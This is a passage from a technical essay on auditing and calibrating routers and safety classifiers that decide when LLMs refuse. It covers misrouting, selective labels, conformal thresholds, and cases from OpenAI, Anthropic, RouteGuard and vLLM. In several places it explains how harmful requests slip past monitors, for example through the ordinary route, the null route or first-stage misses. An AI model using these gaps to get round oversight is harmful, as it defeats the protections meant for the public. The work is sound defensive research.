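Wei and colleagues stress that because humans supply the labels, the estimate is right on average however poor the scoring model is, though a poor model wastes reviewers' time. They advise dividing the scores into layers of equal size, labeling a small pilot sample in each, and using the remaining labels where N_h × √(p_h(1 − p_h)) is largest. Here N_h is the number of items in layer h and p_h is the proportion that are positive. On six Reddit forums, this method reduced the number of labels needed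 by 15% to 42%. In a simulation with a different text classifier, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) reports that sampling evenly from ten score bands cut the standard deviation of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

The scoring model used to audit a router should have as little in common with the router as possible, because a request that both get wrong will end up in the bottom layer, where reviewers are unlikely to see it.

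The bottom layer also limits what the audit can prove. Suppose reviewers find two misrouted requests in the top layer and none in the bottom. The estimate is 2 × 5 = 10, which is exactly right. But finding none in 1,000 requests from the bottom layer is still compatible with a misrouting rate of 0.3%, or 285 of the layer's 95,000 requests. A traffic sample this size therefore can't show that misrouting is rare. A practical compromise is to measure the rate on a large written set and use the traffic sample to look for kinds of request that the set lacks.

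### Reviewing the lenient route

Many review teams look only at what their system has flagged. In the running example, they would read the 135 harmful requests on the biology route and find that 45 of them were ordinary. They would not see the ten biology requests on the ordinary route, so they could not tell whether the router had misrouted ten biology requests or a thousand.

This is the problem of selective labels, which arises when an earlier decision determines which cases get a label. A closely related problem in medicine is called verification bias. In *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026) studied models that read electrocardiograms to detect blocked heart arteries. Only an invasive test can confirm the diagnosis, and doctors order it for a minority of patients. The models did well among tested patients, with an AUROC between 0.740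 and 0.770. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient with the condition above a random one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.) Among untested patients, the AUROC was between 0.381 and 0.478, which is worse than guessing. Those patients had no diagnosis, so the comparison used major cardiac events within 30 days as a substitute, which may explain some of the drop.

Schubert and colleagues explain how a model can do worse than chance. When an ECG looks normal, doctors order the test only if something else worries them, such as the patient's symptoms. Among tested patients, a normal ECG is therefore associated with disease that the ECG can't show, and the model learns to treat it as a bad sign even though it is a good sign among everyone else.

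A router could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the developer reviews requests on the lenient route only when a user reports them or another filter flags them. The bland-looking requests in this sample would be harmful far more often than bland-looking requests in general, and a router retrained on the sample could learn a pattern that doesn't exist in live traffic. The developer can avoid this by reviewing requests chosen at random, either from the whole lenient route or within score bands with known weights.

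Random review finds the router's errors slowly. Of the 865 harmful requests on the ordinary route, ten (1.2%) are about biology. At that rate, reviewers must read about 258 harmful requests from the route to have a 95% chance of finding even one misrouted request, and they must first separate the harmful requests from the harmless traffic. Random review can still reveal that a system misses most of what it should catch. When Wei and colleagues labelled samples of the comments that Reddit moderators had left up, they estimated that moderators of the politics forum had removed at most about 10% of personal attacks.

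*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes a review of this kind that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Risk scores make some items more likely to be sampled but never exclude any, and the reweighted estimates stay comparable when the company changes its enforcement thresholds. A language model assigns the labels, which makes labeling this many items affordable.

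Such a labeller makes mistakes of its own, and they matter most when the target is rare. Say it recognises 90% of biology requests and wrongly labels 1% of the others as biology. Of the 865 harmful requests on the ordinary route, it would label about 18 as biology, nine correctly and nearly nine wrongly, when the true number is ten. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a standard correction from epidemiology:

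corrected rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The labeller gets 90% of biology requests right, which is its sensitivity, and 99% of other requests, which is its specificity. The observed rate is 2.03%, so the corrected rate is 0.0103 / 0.89 = 1.16%, which recovers the ten requests. But the developer also has to estimate the specificity, and an estimate of 98.5% would give about five requests. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against applying the correction indiscriminately, because the variance of the corrected rate grows with the inverse square of the denominator. For a rate near 1%, human review of everything that the model labels biology, plus a random sample of the rest, is safer.

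### How routers do outside their test data

Auditing a router on the wrong requests can be worse than not auditing it, because the result gives false confidence. The open-source project vLLM publishes a router that classifies requests by subject. According to a vLLM bug report from March 2026, the classifier was about 82% accurate on the project's existing evaluation, but the developers had trained it on the same exam questions. It was 78.2% accurate on 14,042 exam questions outside its training data.

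Accuracy on the new questions varied widely by subject, at 94.4% for law, 82.8% for biology and 46.5% for business. On a smaller set, mostly written by hand, the router scored 74.5% on exam-style questions, 60.0% on casually worded ones and 58.0% on ones that spanned two subjects. The router can also shorten long prompts before it classifies them, and the report estimates that this could lower accuracy on those prompts to about 53%. None of these questions was harmful, so the figures don't give a misrouting rate in the sense used here. They do suggest that a router tested on textbook questions will do worse on questions worded the way people actually write.

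When Zhang and Ren had a language model paraphrase the posts in their own test set, their classifier's recall fell from 96.03% to 69.85%. The paraphrases weren't meant to evade the classifier, and an automatic similarity measure rated more than 98% of them as close to the originals. Retraining the classifier with examples from the model logs raised its recall on the logs from 35.96% to 93.26% (83 of 89 texts). Zhang and Ren don't say whether they kept the retraining examples out of the benchmark, so some of this gain may not carry over to new logs.

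Red Hat (2026) also reports that fine-tuning a router that sorts requests by difficulty raised its accuracy from 80.39% to 98.53%. The fine-tuned router made three errors on the 204 test items, which puts an upper limit of 3.8% on its error rate. A language model generated both the training and the test items from the same 48 handwritten prompts, which makes the test easier than live traffic.

Mo and colleagues' RouteGuard system comes closest to the design discussed here. Its router assigns each conversation to one or more of five areas of harm, such as cybersecurity or physical harm, or to none. A small specialised classifier for each assigned area then checks the conversation for violations. If the router assigns no area, no specialist checks the conversation and the system labels it safe. Mo and colleagues call this the null route.

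In this design, a routing error nearly always causes a miss. An unsafe conversation sent to the null route gets no further check. One sent only to the wrong specialist is nearly always missed too, because each specialist was trained to report nothing when a violation belongs to another area. The pass rate on the wrong route is therefore close to 100%, instead of the 30% in the running example, so the system's miss rate can't be much lower than its router's.

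Mo and colleagues don't publish the router's accuracy or test the effect of deliberate routing errors, but they do pair the same specialists with weaker routers. They measure how well each combination tells unsafe conversations from safe ones using F1, which combines precision and recall into one score.

| Router in front of the same five specialists | F1 on familiar sources | F1 on new sources |
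| --- | --- | --- |
| RouteGuard, 8 billion parameters | 91.5 | 66.3 |
| GraphRouter | 82.2 | 54.1 |
| Nearest-neighbour router | 71.5 | 29.5 |

The specialists are the same in every row, so the gaps between rows come from routing. In another experiment, Mo and colleagues replaced the specialists with five classifiers that each covered every category. A version that consulted two of these generalists was slightly better than RouteGuard at naming the type of harm when the router was small, but RouteGuard was better with a larger router. Specialists seem to work better than generalists only when the router is good, which makes sense if generalists can still catch a conversation that the router sends to the wrong classifier.

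RouteGuard's accuracy fell only from 89.2% to 87.1% on new sources, while its F1 fell by 25 points. These figures imply that unsafe conversations made up at least 58% of the familiar test set and at most 26% of the new one. That difference would lower F1 even if the error rates stayed the same. The published numbers are not enough to work out how much recall fell. A fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, one of the single-model filters, had an F1 of 66.1 on the new sources, almost the same as RouteGuard's.

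### What to measure again after a change

A certified rate applies only to one router, one policy and one stream of traffic. If any of these changes, some of the earlier work can still be used.

| What changed | What to redo | What to keep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Router | Confusion matrix and pass rates by route; thresholds too, if they rest on routed groups | Labels; thresholds based on true groups |
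| Definition of a group | Labels, then everything computed from them | Risk scores |
| Risk classifier | Thresholds and pass rates | Confusion matrix |
| Model that answers | Labels, if new abilities change what counts as harmful; thresholds, if the risk classifier reads the model's activations | Confusion matrix, if the labels stand |
| Traffic | Sample, labels, rates and thresholds | Definitions |

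A new router is the quickest change to check, since the developer can run the old labelled sample through it in minutes. The developer should check every group, including those they didn't mean to alter. Adding an area of harm to RouteGuard, for example, leaves the existing specialists unchanged but requires updating the router, which can shift requests between any of the areas.

Fixing a router can invalidate its thresholds. vLLM's *From Text to Multimodal Routing* (2026) reports that when developers tested vLLM's image router on real pictures, it was wrong in 82% of cases. Medical X-rays, for example, scored closer to semiconductors than to medicine. The developers corrected the component that turns images into numbers. According to a vLLM issue from June 2026, the published thresholds, between 0.04 and 0.17, came from the faulty version and no longer fit the scores. The issue requests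 new measurements and a note of which version produced them.

Traffic changes on its own, so the developer needs to check the router regularly. Suppose reviewers label 100 new harmful biology requests each week and raise an alarm if the router has misrouted 16 or more. If the true error rate is 10%, false alarms occur in about 4% of weeks, or twice a year. If the rate doubles to 20%, the probability of an alarm in the first week is 87%. A rise to 12% would usually go unnoticed for weeks. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) warns that the quality of the reviewers' labels can also decline silently. Mixing a few requests with settled labels into each batch would reveal such a decline.

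Adaptive conformal inference adjusts the threshold continuously instead. The developer keeps a working target, a, which starts at the promised rate α = 1%, and computes the threshold from a. After each harmful biology request it updates

a ← a + γ(α − m),

where m is 1 if the system answered the request and 0 if it refused, and γ is a small step such as 0.005. One miss lowers a by 0.00495, and it takes 99 correct refusals to win that back. If a drops to zero or below, the system refuses everything in the group until a is positive again. So a can never fall below −0.005, and adding up the updates shows that the number of misses can't exceed 1% of the requests by more than three, however long the system runs. The proof doesn't need exchangeability, so the bound survives any change in traffic. It covers only the running total, however, and says nothing about the next request.

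A router breaks this argument, because the system can no longer stop all misses by tightening one threshold. In the running example, the ordinary route alone lets through 3% of harmful biology requests. The working target would keep falling until the biology route refused every harmless question, and the overall miss rate would still be above 1%. To restore the guarantee, the update would have to tighten the ordinary route as well, and it would need the outcomes of misrouted requests. If the two classifiers err independently and reviewers read only requests sent to the biology route, the reviewers would see a miss rate of 1% and leave the threshold alone, while the true rate was 3.9%.

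## Setting the router's own cut-off

In the running example, 3% of harmful biology requests get an answer on the ordinary route, however strict the biology threshold is. The developer can reduce that figure by changing the router. A router normally scores each request on how likely it is to be about biology and sends it to the biology route if the score reaches a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off sends more of the harmful biology requests to that route, but it also puts more harmless users under the strict threshold.

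### What a lower cut-off costs

The figures so far describe only harmful requests, so illustrating this trade-off requires a few more invented figures. Suppose the strict threshold refuses 30% of the harmless ordinary requests that reach it, and the lenient threshold refuses 1%. The first row below uses the router's current cut-off, and each later row uses a lower one.

| Harmful biology requests caught | Biology miss rate | Harmless ordinary requests sent to biology | False refusals per 10,000 harmless ordinary requests |
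| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 3.9% | 2% | 158 |
| 95% | 2.45% | 5% | 245 |
| 98% | 1.58% | 15% | 535 |
| 99% | 1.29% | 30% | 970 |
| 100% | 1% | 100% | 3,000 |

Going from 90% to 95% prevents 1.45 misses per 100 harmful biology requests and adds 87 false refusals. Going from 99% to 100% prevents only 0.29 misses and adds 2,030 false refusals.

The miss rates assume that 30% of misrouted requests pass the lenient threshold at every cut-off. That is probably too optimistic for the lower rows, because requests that even a very sensitive router misroutes are more likely to be missed by the risk classifier too. If 80% of misrouted requests pass, the miss rate in the 98% row is 2.58% instead of 1.58%.

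The table also shows that the router alone can't meet the published guarantee, because the miss rate reaches 1% only when the router sends every request to biology. Even if the strict threshold let nothing through, the router would have to catch 96.7% of harmful biology requests to lower the overall miss rate to 1%, or 98.75% if 80% of the misrouted ones pass.

How far to lower the cut-off depends on what happens to a harmless request sent down the sensitive route. It might get a refusal, an answer from a weaker model, or just a second check.

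### A topic filter in front of a reasoning monitor

OpenAI chose the second check for GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model released in February 2026 and the first it treated as highly capable in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier decides whether a prompt or response is related to cybersecurity. If so, a slower reasoning model places it in one of several risk categories, and the category determines whether the user can see it.

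The topical classifier is a router, but its ordinary route has no second threshold. Content it classifies as everyday programming skips the reasoning monitor, leaving the model's refusal training as the main safeguard. Mo and colleagues' null route works the same way.

OpenAI set the cut-off so that the classifier catches at least 90% of cybersecurity content in a sample that resembles live traffic. The sample's labels were synthetic, presumably assigned by a model. The 90% covers all cybersecurity content, most of which is probably legitimate. The classifier might catch more than 90% of the harmful content, because openly malicious requests are easy to recognise, or less than 90%, because attackers disguise their requests. OpenAI gives no separate figure for harmful content, although the miss rate depends on that figure.

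OpenAI tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately hard cases: jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed, and borderline cases between low and high risk. Cybersecurity experts labelled them by hand.

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| Responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

Precision is the share of flags that were correct, so the monitor wrongly flagged about three responses for every one it flagged correctly. OpenAI says it accepted low precision to catch as many dangerous interactions as possible. It also lists as a remaining risk that false alarms fill the review queue and can delay the discovery of real attackers. Neither column describes ordinary traffic, where most cases are easier and harmful ones are much rarer.

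The second stage never receives content that the first stage misses. If the topical classifier catches 90% of harmful prompts, the two stages together can't catch more than 90%, even with a perfect reasoning monitor. Multiplying the two published figures gives 0.90 × 0.778, or about 70% of harmful prompts. This is only an illustration, because the figures come from different test sets, one typical and one deliberately hard, and multiplying them assumes that the two stages err independently. Even if both rates held for the same prompts, the combined recall could be anywhere from 67.8% to 77.8%, depending on how much the errors overlap.

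Checking the response can catch harmful exchanges that the prompt check missed, but only if the topical classifier labels the response as cybersecurity. Suppose it misses both the prompt and the response in 10% of harmful exchanges. If the reasoning monitor's errors on prompts and responses are independent, the system catches 0.90 × (1 − 0.222 × 0.112), or 87.8%, of harmful exchanges. The topical classifier accounts for about four-fifths of the misses.

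A harmless request that the topical classifier sends on is blocked only if the reasoning monitor also misjudges it. Otherwise it just uses some computing time. That is a reason to set the first cut-off lower than in a system that refuses requests sent down the strict route. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 0.90, but a likely reason is the expense of running a reasoning model on more of the traffic.

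OpenAI also softened the effect of false alarms. Its *Cyber Safety* says that high-risk traffic went to GPT-5.2, a model less capable in cybersecurity, and that OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI stopped switching models automatically. Users instead see a notice while they wait for an extra check, and can choose to retry with a faster, weaker model.

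The GPT-5.6 design also deals with part of the first-stage problem. When an account has made many requests that look risky, the extra checks may temporarily run on everything it sends, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. Misclassifying the topic of a request from that account then no longer lets it skip the checks, and other users don't face additional checks. This works only if the system has recognised some of the account's earlier requests as risky.

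### Sending nearly all biology to a weaker model

Anthropic used fallback on a much larger scale when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) write that the safeguards were tuned first for robustness and fell back to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity.

In the running example, this sets the strict threshold to zero. Every request the classifier recognises as biology goes to the weaker model, so that route requires no judgement about harm. Harmful biology requests reach the strong model only when the classifier fails to recognise them as biology. The 3% from the ordinary route remains, and the way to reduce it is to define biology broadly.

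Anthropic calls the extra breadth a safety margin. In its diagram, requests range from clearly benign to clearly harmful, with dual-use requests, which could serve medicine or weapons, in between. Anthropic set the classifier to start blocking before the dual-use range begins, so it also blocks requests that are very likely harmless. This lets it still block a dangerous request that looks somewhat more innocent than it is. Anthropic said the alternative was to hold the model back for weeks or months while it refined the classifier.

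In August 2026 Anthropic narrowed the margin. It rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing benign uses in detail, and asked internal and external experts for comments. It then used the rules to produce new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The improvement was greatest for everyday health and classroom questions, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still triggered a fallback.

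Such a drop can come from moving the cut-off, which also lets more harmful requests through, or from a classifier that better separates harmless from harmful requests, which can reduce false alarms without adding misses. Anthropic made both changes, and separating their effects would require the miss rates before and after. It reports checking that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it published no miss rate with the update.

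The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't measure how many harmful requests still fall back. Suppose 10,000 biology requests fell back before the update, ten of them harmful, and 1,500 fell back afterwards. Those 1,500 could include all ten harmful requests or none of them, and the reduction would be 85% either way.

### The filters on current models

Claude Fable 5.2 keeps the same basic design. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, classifiers check every request and everything else the model reads, including files and search results, so a document can trigger a fallback even when the user's words would not. The conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, so one false alarm can affect many later answers. A count of flagged requests would not capture this effect.

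The right cut-off also depends on the model that would answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 has no biology fallback because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could create significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable and has biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's.

| Model the user chose | Dual-use biology request | Offensive cybersecurity request |
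| --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2 | A large fraction go to Opus 5 | May go to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5.5 | Goes to Opus 5 | May go to Opus 4.8 |
| Opus 5 | No fallback | May go to Opus 4.8 |

Neither page gives error rates, but the billing rules show how they compare across categories. Anthropic charges for some of the requests it blocks in the categories where it says its false-positive rates were lowest as of September 2026: biology, frontier AI development and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. It doesn't charge for cybersecurity requests it blocks before any output, and it tells Fable users to expect high fallback rates in that field.

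Readers comparing such statements need to check what counts as a false positive in each. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity because the model was more capable, yet reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It defined false positives there as uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", so harmless requests blocked deliberately as part of the margin may not count. In its August post on biology, Anthropic did count harmless requests inside the margin. In the sense used here, blocked harmless requests are false refusals in both cases.

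OpenAI released its latest flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, on November 17, 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's assessment that the model meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also adjusted the model's refusal boundaries for high-risk requests after finding it less resistant to jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model's predecessor to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

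SecureBio's outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra shows how the model can respond when a classifier misses a request. The *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) compares versions of the model with and without the biology classifiers on a benchmark of requests related to evading screening. With the classifiers off, an early version rarely refused. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request. Versions with the full production safeguards refused throughout, so testing only the complete system would not have revealed the weakness.

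The versions without classifiers approximate what happens when the classifiers fail to recognise a request. The early version would usually have answered such a request, which corresponds to a pass rate close to 100% on the wrong route. The updated version reduced that rate to zero on this benchmark without changing the classifiers' cut-offs. A developer who can't accept the drawbacks of a lower cut-off can also reduce misses this way.

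Anthropic no longer relies on wide margins to release new models sooner. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company paused the general release of new advanced models on November 30, 2026. According to WORLD's *Anthropic pauses widespread release of new advanced AI models* (2026), it must have better internal systems for flagging harmful use before it ends the pause. Existing models remain available. The company separately delayed training its next model until January, a decision that Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, links to security and alignment.

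### A cut-off with a guarantee

None of these companies has published a guarantee for its cut-off. One method for providing a guarantee was developed to save money, by having a router send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Uddin and Bauer, 2026) gives a way to choose the cut-off so that the failure rate among questions sent to the cheap model stays at or below a target α, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data.

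1. Train a simple classifier to score how likely it is that the cheap model will do for a question. Questions that score at or above the cut-off go to the cheap model.
2. Take labelled questions held out from training. For each possible cut-off, count the n questions that would go to the cheap model and the k failures among them.
3. Compute the Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the failure rate. This is the rate at which k or fewer failures in n questions would have a probability of exactly δ.
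4. Use the lowest cut-off whose upper limit is no more than α. If there is none, send everything to the expensive model.

The upper limit is the same kind of exact limit used in the audit, where ten routing errors in 100 gave a limit of 16.4%. Using it leaves a margin that shrinks as n grows.

Uddin and Bauer tested the method with Mixtral-8x7B as the cheap model and GPT-4 as the expensive one. GPT-4 cost 24.5 times as much per question. They set δ to 10% and compared the method with ordinary tuning, which picks the lowest cut-off that meets the target on a validation set and leaves no margin. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MMLU contains exam questions in 57 subjects.

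| Questions and target | Method | Sent to the cheap model | Failures among those |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 30% | Guaranteed cut-off | 36.7% | 28.0% |
| GSM8K, 30% | Ordinary tuning | 59.6% | 31.7% |
| MMLU, 20% | Guaranteed cut-off | 90.3% | 19.1% |
| MMLU, 20% | Ordinary tuning | 92.6% | 19.6% |

On GSM8K, the router cuts costs by 35% with the guarantee, compared with 58% under ordinary tuning. If the cheap model's share of questions was the same in calibration as in the test, it would have received about 410 calibration questions. With that many questions, the observed failure rate has to be about 27% or lower for the upper limit on the failure rate to stay within 30%.

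The case for the method rests on the mathematics, because the experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Ordinary tuning missed its target by 1.7 percentage points on roughly 670 test questions, which is about one standard error. A router with a true failure rate of exactly 30% would miss by at least that much about one time in six. Uddin and Bauer also report only one random split of the data, while the guarantee allows a failure in one split out of ten.

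### When a target is out of reach

A guarantee is useful only if the router is good enough to send something to the cheap model. Uddin and Bauer give a quick check. Let π be the share of all questions that are safe to send there, TPR the share of safe questions that the router sends, and FPR the share of unsafe ones that it sends. The failure rate among the questions sent is

(1 − π) × FPR / [(1 − π) × FPR + π × TPR].

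Requiring this to be at most α and rearranging gives

TPR / FPR ≥ C, where C = (1 − π)(1 − α) / (πα).

The router must be at least C times as likely to send a safe question to the cheap model as an unsafe one. If C is 1 or less, the developer can send every question to the cheap model. For Mixtral, C was 1.28 on GSM8K and 1.10 on MMLU, so weak routers were enough. For Code Llama 34B on MMLU, C was 10.92, and Uddin and Bauer consider safe routing essentially impossible in that case.

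The same check works for the running example if "safe" means that a harmful request is not about biology and so belongs on the ordinary route. Then π is 0.9. The router sends 95% of the ordinary requests to that route and 10% of the biology ones, a ratio of 9.5. For a target of 1%, C is (0.1 × 0.99) / (0.9 × 0.01) = 11, so the router's ratio is slightly too low. In the confusion matrix, ten of the 865 harmful requests on the ordinary route are about biology, or 1.2%, which is also just above the target.

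### From the cheap model to the lenient route

Substituting biology for failure is necessary because Uddin and Bauer's definition of "unsafe" does not involve harm. They call a question unsafe to route to the cheap model only if that model gets it wrong and the expensive one gets it right. If both get it wrong, the question counts as safe, because routing it to the cheap model lost nothing.

The guarantee also covers all the questions sent to the cheap model as a whole, so failures could exceed 20% in one of the 57 MMLU subjects while the overall rate stays within the target. A refusal system has a further difficulty because the guarantee applies to the routed group. Even if the router met the 1% target on the ordinary route, eight of the 100 harmful biology requests could still be there. Allowing only one would require a target of about 0.12%. Certifying that target at δ = 10% would take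 nearly 2,000 harmful requests on the ordinary route, none of them about biology.

The search tries many cut-offs and takes the lowest one that passes, so a bad cut-off could pass because of a lucky run of calibration questions. This isn't a concern if the failure rate falls steadily as the cut-off rises. Uddin and Bauer found that it nearly always did, in 99.3% of steps on GSM8K and 99.8% on MMLU.

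Fixed-sequence testing, an alternative they mention, avoids the assumption. The developer fixes a list of cut-offs in advance, starts with the one that sends the fewest questions to the cheap model, and tests each in turn until one fails. The developer can end up with a bad cut-off only if the first bad one on the list passes its test, and the chance of that is at most δ. The first cut-off on the list must have enough examples to be able to pass, which for a 1% target and δ = 10% means at least 230 examples with no failures.

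To get a guarantee for requests that are truly about biology, a developer can apply the conformal recipe to the router's score, which avoids both the search and the conversion between groups. With 999 harmful biology requests, the cut-off is the tenth-lowest of their biology scores, and a new harmful biology request goes to the ordinary route with probability at most 1%. The developer doesn't need to check monotonicity, because raising the cut-off can only misroute more of these requests.

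With a strict threshold calibrated to 1%, bound (1) then limits the biology miss rate to 2%. Both calculations can use the same 999 examples, since the bound only adds two probabilities. But false refusals among harmless ordinary requests rise from 158 to 970 per 10,000 (first table, 99% row).

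## Setting the thresholds when group labels are uncertain

Besides lowering the router's cut-off, the developer can account for the router's mistakes when choosing the thresholds. Four procedures do this, and they differ mainly in what the developer knows about the true groups: reviewers' labels, a limit on how often the router overlooks a group, a confusion matrix, or a probability for each request.

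### Calibrating the whole pipeline

If reviewers have labelled the true group of each calibration request, the developer can run the complete system on those requests and count the misses.

1. Collect harmful requests with reviewed group labels, none of them used in training.
2. Run each one through the deployed router and risk classifier, and record its route and score.
3. Before looking at the results, write down a list of threshold pairs (one threshold for each route), from the strictest pair to the most lenient.
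4. Go down the list. For each pair, count the misses in every true group and compute an upper confidence limit on each group's miss rate.
5. Stop at the first pair where a limit exceeds its group's target, and use the pair before it.

This again applies fixed-sequence testing, but to pairs of thresholds instead of router cut-offs. With 95% limits, the chance of choosing a pair that breaks any group's target is at most 5%. The procedure assumes that the labels are right and that live harmful requests come from the same source as the sample. It doesn't assume that the two classifiers err independently, because the count includes any overlap between their errors.

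For biology, let s be the miss rate on the strict route and l the miss rate on the lenient route. The thresholds must satisfy

0.9s + 0.1l ≤ 1%.

| Miss rate on the strict route (s) | Highest miss rate allowed on the lenient route (l) |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 10% |
| 0.25% | 7.75% |
| 0.5% | 5.5% |
| 0.75% | 3.25% |
| 1% | 1% |

The original strict threshold gives s = 1%, which uses almost the whole budget and lets the lenient route answer only 1% of the biology requests that reach it. If the developer tightens the strict threshold until s = 0.5%, the lenient route can answer up to 5.5% of them. It currently answers 30%, or 80% if the errors are correlated, so the developer must also lower the ordinary threshold well below 0.7.

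The developer can adjust a third setting, the router's cut-off. If the router catches 98% of harmful biology requests, the condition becomes 0.98s + 0.02l ≤ 1%, and s = 0.5% allows l = 25.5%. If misrouted requests still pass 30% of the time at that cut-off, the ordinary threshold needs only a slight change to bring that rate down to 25.5%. False refusals would be somewhat above the 535 per 10,000 harmless ordinary requests calculated earlier for that router.

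With 999 harmful biology requests, the confidence limit stays within 1% only if the system answers at most four of them across both routes combined. Deng, Ardeshir and Hsu (2023), in *Group conditional validity via multi-group learning*, quote a simpler general bound, which adds √(ln(1/δ)/2n) to the target. For 999 examples and δ = 5%, it adds 3.9 percentage points, and reducing that to half a point would take about 60,000 examples. The exact limit is tighter because it accounts for the fact that rare events vary less.

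A developer who accepts a guarantee that holds on average over calibration sets can allow nine misses instead of four. Suppose the strict threshold is fixed in advance and four of the 999 requests get past it on the biology route. The system answers those four regardless of the ordinary threshold. The developer then sets the ordinary threshold at the sixth-lowest score among the misrouted biology requests, which lets five more through.

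The ranking argument still works. Sort the biology requests by how high the ordinary threshold must be before the system answers them. The four come first, then the misrouted requests in order of score, then the requests that the biology route refuses. As before, the system answers a new request only if it lands in the first ten of the 1,000 places. (If ten or more requests got past the strict threshold, the developer would have to lower that threshold too.)

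The guarantee holds only for one mix of routes. If new phrasings raise the misrouting rate from 10% to 20%, the miss rate with s = 0.5% and l = 5.5% becomes 0.4% + 1.1% = 1.5%, although neither threshold has changed. Labelling errors also undermine the guarantee. If reviewers mistake a disguised biology request for an ordinary one, they leave it out of the biology count, and the measured biology miss rate is too low.

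### Applying the strictest plausible threshold

A router can also return every group that a request might plausibly belong to. The system then applies the strictest of those groups' thresholds.

1. For each group, take labelled harmful examples and find the cut-off on the router's score for that group that only a share ε of them fall below. The conformal recipe gives this cut-off.
2. For a live request, list every group whose score reaches its cut-off.
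3. Refuse if the risk score reaches the lowest threshold among the listed groups. If the list is empty, use the lowest threshold of all.

As in bound (1), a harmful request gets an answer only if it scores below its own group's threshold or the list omits its group. So

P(miss | G = g) ≤ α + ε.

The two shares can be any size, and setting both to 0.5% restores the 1% guarantee for biology. With 999 harmful biology requests, the developer uses the fifth-lowest biology score for the router and the fifth-lowest risk score for the threshold. A 0.5% target requires at least 199 examples.

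With only two groups, this amounts to lowering the router's cut-off. The list is more useful when there are several sensitive groups. Suppose a cybersecurity group has a threshold of 0.3, and someone asks for a program that orders DNA from a supplier. The router lists both biology and cybersecurity instead of choosing one, and biology's threshold of 0.2 applies because it is the lower of the two.

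The bound assumes the worst possible overlap between the classifiers' errors, which may not occur. If omitted requests pass the lenient threshold 30% of the time, the true biology miss rate is about 0.65%, and the system refuses more harmless requests than the guarantee requires.

This procedure causes many false refusals in the running example. It needs a router that catches 99.5% of harmful biology requests, and one that catches 99% already causes 970 false refusals per 10,000 harmless ordinary requests. Calibrating the whole pipeline at the present router cut-off causes fewer false refusals, as long as the tightened ordinary threshold refuses less than about 9% of harmless ordinary requests.

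The idea resembles an older method for overlapping groups with known membership. Deng and colleagues describe that method as computing a prediction interval for every group that contains the new case and using essentially the widest one. The resulting interval is valid for each group, but it can be far too cautious when some groups are much harder to predict than others.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (Bairaktari, Wu and Wu, 2025) uses a version of this method as a baseline for cases whose group is unknown. It applies the strictest group threshold to every case. In the running example, that would put all harmless ordinary requests under the strict threshold and cause 3,000 false refusals per 10,000. A list of plausible groups avoids most of those refusals when the router can confidently rule out biology.

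### Inverting the confusion matrix

Sometimes the developer has a large log of harmful requests with risk scores and routes, but reviewers have labelled the true groups of only a small audit sample. The audit gives the confusion matrix. If the two classifiers err independently given the true group, the developer can use the matrix and the log to work out the distribution of risk scores in each true group.

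Take the lenient threshold of 0.7, and let b and o be the shares of harmful biology and harmful ordinary requests that score below it. The developer can't observe b or o directly, but can count the low-scoring requests on each route. With independent errors there are 31.5 on the biology route and 88.5 on the ordinary route, on average, so

90b + 45o = 31.5
10b + 855o = 88.5.

Multiplying the first equation by 19 and subtracting the second gives 1,700b = 510, so b = 30%. Substituting this into the first equation gives o = 10%. These are the figures the example started with.

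The audit needs to supply only the two misrouting rates, 10% and 5%. The correction used earlier for a language model's labelling mistakes then works for the router's. For any kind of harmful request, if C_b is the number on the biology route and C_o the number on the ordinary route, the number that truly belong to biology is

(0.95 × C_b − 0.05 × C_o) / 0.85.

The formula gives 100 when applied to all harmful requests, with 135 on one route and 865 on the other, and 30 when applied to those that score below 0.7. The developer repeats this for each candidate threshold to find b at every score, then picks two thresholds that satisfy 0.9s + 0.1l ≤ 1%.

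The denominator is 1 minus the sum of the two misrouting rates, so a worse router magnifies chance variation in the counts. Suppose the log holds 100,000 harmful requests, of which 10,000 are about biology, and a candidate threshold lets through 1% of the biology requests and 0.2% of the ordinary ones.

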